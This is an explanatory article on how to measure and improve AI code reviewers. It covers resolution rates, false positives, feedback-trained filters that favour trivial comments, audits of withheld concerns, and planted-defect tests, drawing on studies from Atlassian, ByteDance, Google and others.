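Companies also disagree about what counts as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues checked whether someone had marked the discussion as resolved on GitHub. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, instead reports how often a language model judged that the code's author had addressed a comment before merging:

| AI reviewer | Discussions marked resolved | Comments judged addressed |
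|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 72.9% | 46.7% |
| Cursor's Bugbot | 67.2% | 78.1% |
| Codex | 54.8% | 45.1% |

Copilot is ahead of Bugbot by one measure and far behind it by the other. The projects were different, and Zhao's figures come from Bugbot's maker, but the definitions probably explain part of the gap, because anyone can close a discussion without changing the code. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes a company where developers labelled 73.8% of a bot's comments "Resolved", and suggests that some may have used the label for comments they had decided not to act on.

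Zhao also describes Bugbot's unresolved findings as false positives, which the CodeRabbit replies give good reason to doubt.

Checking whether the flagged lines changed is harder to game, but lines change for many reasons. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject quantities of zero or less but accepts −3. After a reviewer points this out, the programmer first reformats the line, then rejects negative numbers but still allows zero, and finally fixes the function properly by moving the check into a helper. A later edit to the helper lets zero through again. A measure that looks for changed lines counts the comment as resolved from the reformatting onwards.

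Alenezi built 441 artificial histories of this kind and tested the code after every change. In 631 cases the defect was still present, but the changed-line measure counted 460 (73%) as resolved. It also missed 41 real fixes that added code around the flagged line without touching it. The 73% depends on how many cosmetic edits and relapses the histories contained, so it is a poor estimate of the rate in real projects. AI agents also wrote three tests for each concern, using the review comment and the original code. Rerunning these tests as the code changed reduced the error from 73% to 13%.

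Google had better results with the reviewer described in *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), which checks code against the company's written best practices. When a comment appeared resolved, the code author's change had addressed the problem in 80% of cases. Google lowered its estimate of the resolution rate to about 40% to exclude the other 20%. Any team can make the same correction by checking a few dozen comments that appear resolved.

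### Wrong comments that developers obey

When an author believes a false comment and changes correct code, the resolution rate still counts the comment as a success. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed at Microsoft had seen people introduce problems this way.

On LWN, iabervon pointed out that false positives can make code worse as well as waste time. Discussions of AI review usually assume developers will fix the real bugs and ignore the false ones, but a reviewer that catches half of the bugs does more harm than good if its other comments lead developers to add twice as many. Another reader called this worry overblown, accepting that Sashiko must sometimes be confidently wrong but thinking it was rare.

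In the 1,000-function example, developers using the original reviewer fixed 3.9 defects and acted on 12.1 false reports. If about one in three of those needless changes adds a bug, the reviewer does as much harm as good. With the stricter reviewer, developers fixed 6.7 defects and acted on 3.3 false reports, so each needless change would have to add two bugs to cancel out the benefit. Convincing mistakes are therefore most dangerous when a reviewer is usually wrong.

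A team can look for this harm by tracing later bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs, then checking whether an AI comment prompted those changes. Every version of a patch stays public on the kernel's mailing lists, so anyone could compare the version before Sashiko's comment with the one after it.

### Correcting the instructions

When a developer explains why a comment is wrong, the simplest response is to change the AI reviewer's instructions. Chris Mason, who wrote the kernel review instructions that Sashiko started from, does this in public. An AI review had warned that some code might use a NULL pointer, and in December 2025 the developer Jonas Gorski explained that another check had already ruled that out. Mason (2025) reproduced the mistake, rewrote the instructions about pointers that other checks protect, and planned to test them on more changes before releasing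 them.

The model still didn't handle Gorski's patch consistently. Mason thought the case was at the limit of what Claude could infer from general instructions. Adding facts about the kernel's networking code might have fixed the problem, but Mason was trying to avoid playing "whack-a-mole" by writing a new instruction for every mistake.

Because a model's output varies, a correct result after a change to its instructions may be luck. If the old instructions produced the false alarm in half of all runs, three clean runs in a row would happen one time in eight even without any improvement. The new instructions can also make the model miss real bugs by assuming too readily that another check protects a pointer. A team should therefore run the new instructions several times on the old false alarm and on a collection of known bugs. Mason (2026) split the review into separate tasks in *AI review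 prompt updates* but kept the previous instructions available so that users could compare the two versions' cost and effectiveness.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 55% of developers had used or seen AI instructions specific to a repository or team, and 25% had seen people feed corrections from reviews back into the AI reviewer. But 17% said at least half the time the AI repeated a mistake it had instructions to avoid. One interviewee found that AI agents applied documented decisions more strictly than the team had intended.

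Instructions can also go out of date. A note that a driver deletes its objects only at shutdown will suppress correct use-after-free warnings once somebody changes the driver to delete them earlier. The note should name the code it depends on, so the team knows to recheck the note when that code changes.

Some systems write such rules automatically. Bugbot drafts them from downvotes, replies and human comments about problems it missed. It tests each draft on new pull requests, and can later switch off a rule that gets negative reactions. According to Zhao, more than 110,000 repositories have this feature turned on, and it has produced over 44,000 rules. Bugbot's resolution rate rose from 52% to nearly 80%, but Zhao attributes the rise to earlier offline experiments, so it is not evidence that the learned rules work.

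*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) describes Kleene, the code reviewer at the Japanese company GA technologies. Kleene turns a human review comment into a rule only if a model, given the same code without the comment, fails to make the same point in up to three attempts. This avoids storing advice that the model doesn't need. Even so, of 464 rules that had a chance to be used over 65 days, Kleene never cited 205, and only 94 led to a recorded code change.

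### Filters trained on past reactions

A team with thousands of past comments can train a second model to predict which new ones developers will act on. The software company Atlassian trained such a filter on more than 53,000 comments, labelled only by whether the code's author later changed the line commented on. The filter scores each new comment from 0 to 1, and Atlassian chose the cut-off by testing different values with live users.

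With the filter, the resolution rate reached 40–45%, close to the 45% that Atlassian measured for human reviewers. The rate fell from about 40% to 33% when Atlassian extended the AI reviewer from a few repositories to all of them, and recovered after retraining on the new data. Replacing the model that wrote the comments made little difference.

Atlassian's filter scores each comment using only its text, not the code. A well-written warning about a use-after-free in the kernel patch would get the same score whether or not every caller holds a reference that prevents the bug. The filter can learn what kinds of comments developers like, but it can't check whether a particular comment is true.

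Lin, Liang and colleagues trained small models to predict which CodeRabbit comments developers would reject, and the best had an F1 score of 76%. Always predicting rejection might score almost as well. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments in the data, so this approach would score 72% if the reported score refers to rejections and the test data had the same mix.

*BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's code reviewer, which has 219 rules and uses one model to find possible problems and a second to filter out mistakes. Expert staff check a sample of its comments every day to measure precision. The company also tracks an "Outdated Rate", which is the percentage of comments developers saw where somebody then changed the flagged lines.

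Making comments more accurate was not enough to make developers act on them. Over 18 weeks, precision rose from about 25% to a peak of 75%, but the Outdated Rate for Go code stayed near 15% for the first ten weeks even as precision improved. It later rose to about 20%, and reached 26.7% after ByteDance began removing rules that performed poorly, including some that were usually correct but that developers ignored. The rate for human reviewers was 35–46%.

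### How acceptance favours trivial comments

Removing rules that developers ignore reduces noise, but it can also remove the warnings that matter most. These are some of the rates at ByteDance:

| Subject of the comment | Followed by a change to the flagged lines |
|---|---|
| Spelling error | 31.5% |
| Missing or inappropriate code comment | 26.3% |
| Incorrect concurrency control | 17.9% |
| SQL injection (a way to attack a database) | 11.5% |
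| Variable naming conventions | 5.9% |

Developers acted on spelling corrections almost twice as often as on concurrency warnings, the category that would include the suspected use-after-free. Spelling mistakes are much quicker to confirm and fix, and the concurrency warnings may also have been wrong more often. The SQL injection figure is weak evidence, since 3 changes out of 26 comments would give 11.54%. The result for naming conventions shows that developers don't accept every trivial comment.

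A filter trained on these reactions would learn to rank comments about spelling above comments about concurrency. Suppose a reviewer makes 60 comments about names, half of which lead to a change, and 40 about possible bugs, a quarter of which do. Its resolution rate is 40%. If it stops reporting bugs, the rate rises to 50%, but the team loses ten bug fixes.

The bias isn't the same everywhere. In *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?*, Goldman, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that developers at Atlassian resolved 43.3% of comments about readability and 41.9% of those about bugs, but only 28.6% of those about design. A filter trained on this data would mainly suppress design comments. The design rate may be lower partly because the study counted a comment as resolved only if the exact line it was on changed, and developers often fix design problems elsewhere.

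Teams can reduce the bias by judging truth and importance separately. The filter in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) uses language models to score whether each comment is a nitpick, whether the problem is imaginary and how serious it would be. It discards comments that do badly on either of the first two scores and ranks the rest by seriousness. The scores don't use developers' reactions, but they are only as good as the models that produce them. A team that prefers to learn from reactions can train and test on each type of comment separately, so that comments about spelling are compared only with each other.

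A filter also gets no feedback on the comments it withholds. If it wrongly learns that concurrency warnings are worthless, it will stop showing them and never receive the data that would correct it.

### Auditing withheld concerns

A team has to log the concerns its filter withholds in order to check whether any were useful. Each entry should include the code version, the suspected failure, the evidence, the confidence and severity, and the reason for withholding it. Kleene already keeps such records. Over the 65 days, it produced 13,287 possible comments and withheld 5,590 of them, but Asada and colleagues note that one can't tell from these counts whether it was right to withhold them.

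To estimate how many real defects the reviewer withheld, someone has to check a random sample of the withheld concerns. If the log contains 1,000 of them and an expert checks 100 and finds 4 real defects, the best estimate for the whole log is about 40. Because the sample contains so few defects, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 11 to 99. Checking four times as many concerns would at least halve the interval's width. At 10 minutes each, the first 100 checks take about 17 hours.

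Now suppose the reviewer reported 100 real defects in the same period. That is about 71% of the 140 real defects it had suspected, though the true figure could be from 50% to 90%. Its overall recall is lower, because the log doesn't include defects it never suspected.

Forty missed defects don't prove that the threshold is too high, because an ordinary concern with a 4% chance of being real is far below the 31% at which, by the earlier formula, it becomes worth showing. The audit is more useful for finding groups of concerns that are real much more often than the reviewer estimated, or concerns about defects so harmful that they are worth showing even at 4%.

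A team can learn more by sampling those groups more heavily. Say that 100 of the 1,000 concerns were just below the threshold and the other 900 were much weaker. The expert checks 50 from each group and finds 12 real defects in the first and 1 in the second. The estimate is then

(12/50) × 100 + (1/50) × 900 = 24 + 18 = 42

It would be a mistake to pool the samples, since 13 real defects out of 100 would suggest 130 in total.

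The expert shouldn't know which concerns the reviewer withheld, because that knowledge could make them look less carefully. Mixing in some concerns that developers saw would prevent this. The expert also needs to be able to answer "undecided". Kang and colleagues couldn't settle 38% of the old warnings they checked by hand, and a use-after-free that depends on timing is likely to be hard to settle too. If the sample contains 4 real defects and 10 undecided cases, the estimate for the whole log is between 40 and 140 real defects, depending on how many undecided cases are real, before allowing for sampling error.

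An easier check is to search the log for each bug that got through review and was fixed later. Sashiko's developers did something similar when they tested the tool on bugs with known fixes. This check covers only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, but those are often the ones that did harm.

### Planted defects

An audit can't find defects that the reviewer never suspected. To estimate how often the reviewer misses defects, a team can plant some in copies of real changes and count how many it reports. Each planted defect should be paired with a harmless version of the same change. For the kernel patch, one version would have a caller that holds no reference, while in the otherwise identical version every caller would hold one. A reviewer that flags both has recognised the familiar four lines without checking the callers.

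Asada and colleagues tested Kleene's rules with ten such pairs. Without any rule, a model correctly reported 3 of the 10 problems and requested an unwarranted change in 4 of the 10 twins. With the relevant rule, it reported all 10 problems and still made 4 unwarranted requests. The rules improved recall without adding false alarms, though the test was small.

Planted defects can also test human reviewers. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) reports that human reviewers at Atlassian wrote 35.6% fewer comments after the company introduced its AI reviewer. The AI may have already raised the same points, or people may have come to rely on it and read less carefully. If the team plants defects that the AI is known to miss and people find fewer of them each month, the second explanation becomes more likely.

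A team can track trust in the comments themselves by showing developers correct comments on planted defects alongside convincing but false comments on sound code. Suppose that developers act on 60% of the correct comments and 20% of the false ones in March, and on 40% and 5% in September. They have become more sceptical, but also slightly better at telling the two kinds apart, because *d′*, the measure of sensitivity from the alarm research, has risen from about 1.1 to 1.4. A resolution rate would show only the fall from 60% to 40%, which looks like alert fatigue.

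Developers should know that such tests happen, but not when, and the team must make sure that neither a planted defect nor a needless "fix" can reach the real code. The tests also take up developers' attention, and a developer who keeps finding that warnings were tests may take the next one less seriously.

### Showing borderline concerns at random

A team can also choose at random whether to show a concern that is close to the threshold. The expected benefit of showing such a concern roughly equals the expected downside, so choosing at random loses very little. Concerns about severe harm have a lower threshold and should be included in the experiment only if they are close to that lower threshold.

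Showing only a random subset of borderline comments reveals how much the comments change what people do. Suppose the reviewer has 200 borderline concerns and shows a random 100. Authors change the flagged line in 35 of the 100 cases with a comment and in 20 of the 100 without one. The resolution rate is 35%, but the comments account for only about 15 of those 35 changes. Checking which concerns were real would show whether the extra changes fixed defects or altered sound code. The results also provide data that a filter otherwise lacks on the concerns it would have withheld.

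Choosing separately for each concern can't measure the effect on trust, because every developer sees some of the extra comments. For that, the team needs the trial described earlier, which shows the extra comments to one randomly chosen group of developers but not to another. A useful approximation for the number of comments about confirmed defects needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

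where *p* is the average share that developers act on and *d* is the difference the team wants to detect. To detect a fall from 70% to 60%, it would need about 16 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.01, or 364 comments per group. It would need more in practice, because one developer's responses tend to resemble each other. A large company could collect that many in a few months, while a small team might wait years and would learn more from an audit.
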